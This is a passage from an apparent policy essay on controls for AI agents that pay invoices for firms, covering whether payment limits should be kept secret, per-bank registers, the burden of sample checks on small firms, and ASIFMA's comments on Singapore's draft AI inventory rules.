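Canadian departments must publish the final results of their assessments, and people affected by a government decision have good reason to want them. Firm B's suppliers have much less reason to know its payment limits. If the firm published those limits, a fraudster would know to send a bill for 9,900 euros rather than 12,000.

Keeping the limits secret gives only partial protection, since a fraudster could send bills of different sizes and see which the firm pays quickly. The limits therefore have to work even against someone who knows them. Firm B's daily limit of 40,000 euros would let through four false invoices for 9,900 euros each on the first day. If they all named a new account, none would be paid without the clerk's approval. An attacker who had taken over an existing supplier's bank account could still be paid for all four.

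A single national register would be a more tempting target, because a thief who copied it could sort every firm in the country by how much its agent pays unattended. Each bank could more safely keep its own customers' entries, as it already does with their other payment limits. The regulator could ask banks for totals at each level and inspect individual entries when it had a reason. A firm's security team would keep its own copy next to the SBOM to find agents that both contain a flawed component and pay unattended.

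Outsiders affected by an agent need different information. The gym needed to know that it was dealing with an agent and whom to contact about it. One of Chan and colleagues' IDs could provide that information without disclosing any limits.

The cost of this secrecy is that journalists and researchers couldn't check whether the rule worked. Publishing the totals would help a little.

### The cost to small firms

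Firm B would spend about four hours a month on sample checks, at five minutes each, compared with 79 hours if its clerk had to approve every invoice. A bakery that lets an agent pay 30 bills a month would check one or two. At the same 1 per cent error rate, it would make a wrong payment about once every three months, and the checks would almost never catch it. The rule could therefore exempt firms from sample checks if their daily limit was below, say, 1,000 euros. Exempt firms would still have the bank's limits and the approval of new accounts, which take little regular work.

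Commenting on the inventory in the Singapore draft, ASIFMA warned that a full record of every AI use, model and third-party feature could create "immense operational burden" and discourage firms from adopting AI. It proposed full entries for higher-risk uses and a minimal set of fields for the rest. It also asked for templates for smaller institutions, although some members feared these would become requirements. ASIFMA represents the firms that would bear the burden and gave no estimate of it in hours or money, but the bakery example is a good argument for its proposal.

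ASIFMA also noted that the draft didn't say whether several agents running on one system need separate entries. The bank can keep one entry per login. Ten agents that share a login would share its limits, so splitting the work among more agents wouldn't let a firm pay out more.

It also objected that a "kill switch" may not be feasible for some systems, where slowing the AI down or disabling part of it might be more practical. For the invoice agent, the bank can block the login, which stops new payments even if the agent keeps running.

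Banks would bear most of the setup cost, because they would have to offer separate logins for agents and enforce each agent's declared limits. A large bank could spread that cost over more customers than a small one.

The rule also relies on the bank as an intermediary between the agent and the money. A general office agent can reach the firm's own customer database without going through an outside intermediary, so the firm would have to rate the risk and apply the controls itself, as OSFI will expect of banks. A regulator might discover a false entry only by inspecting the firm or after something had gone wrong.
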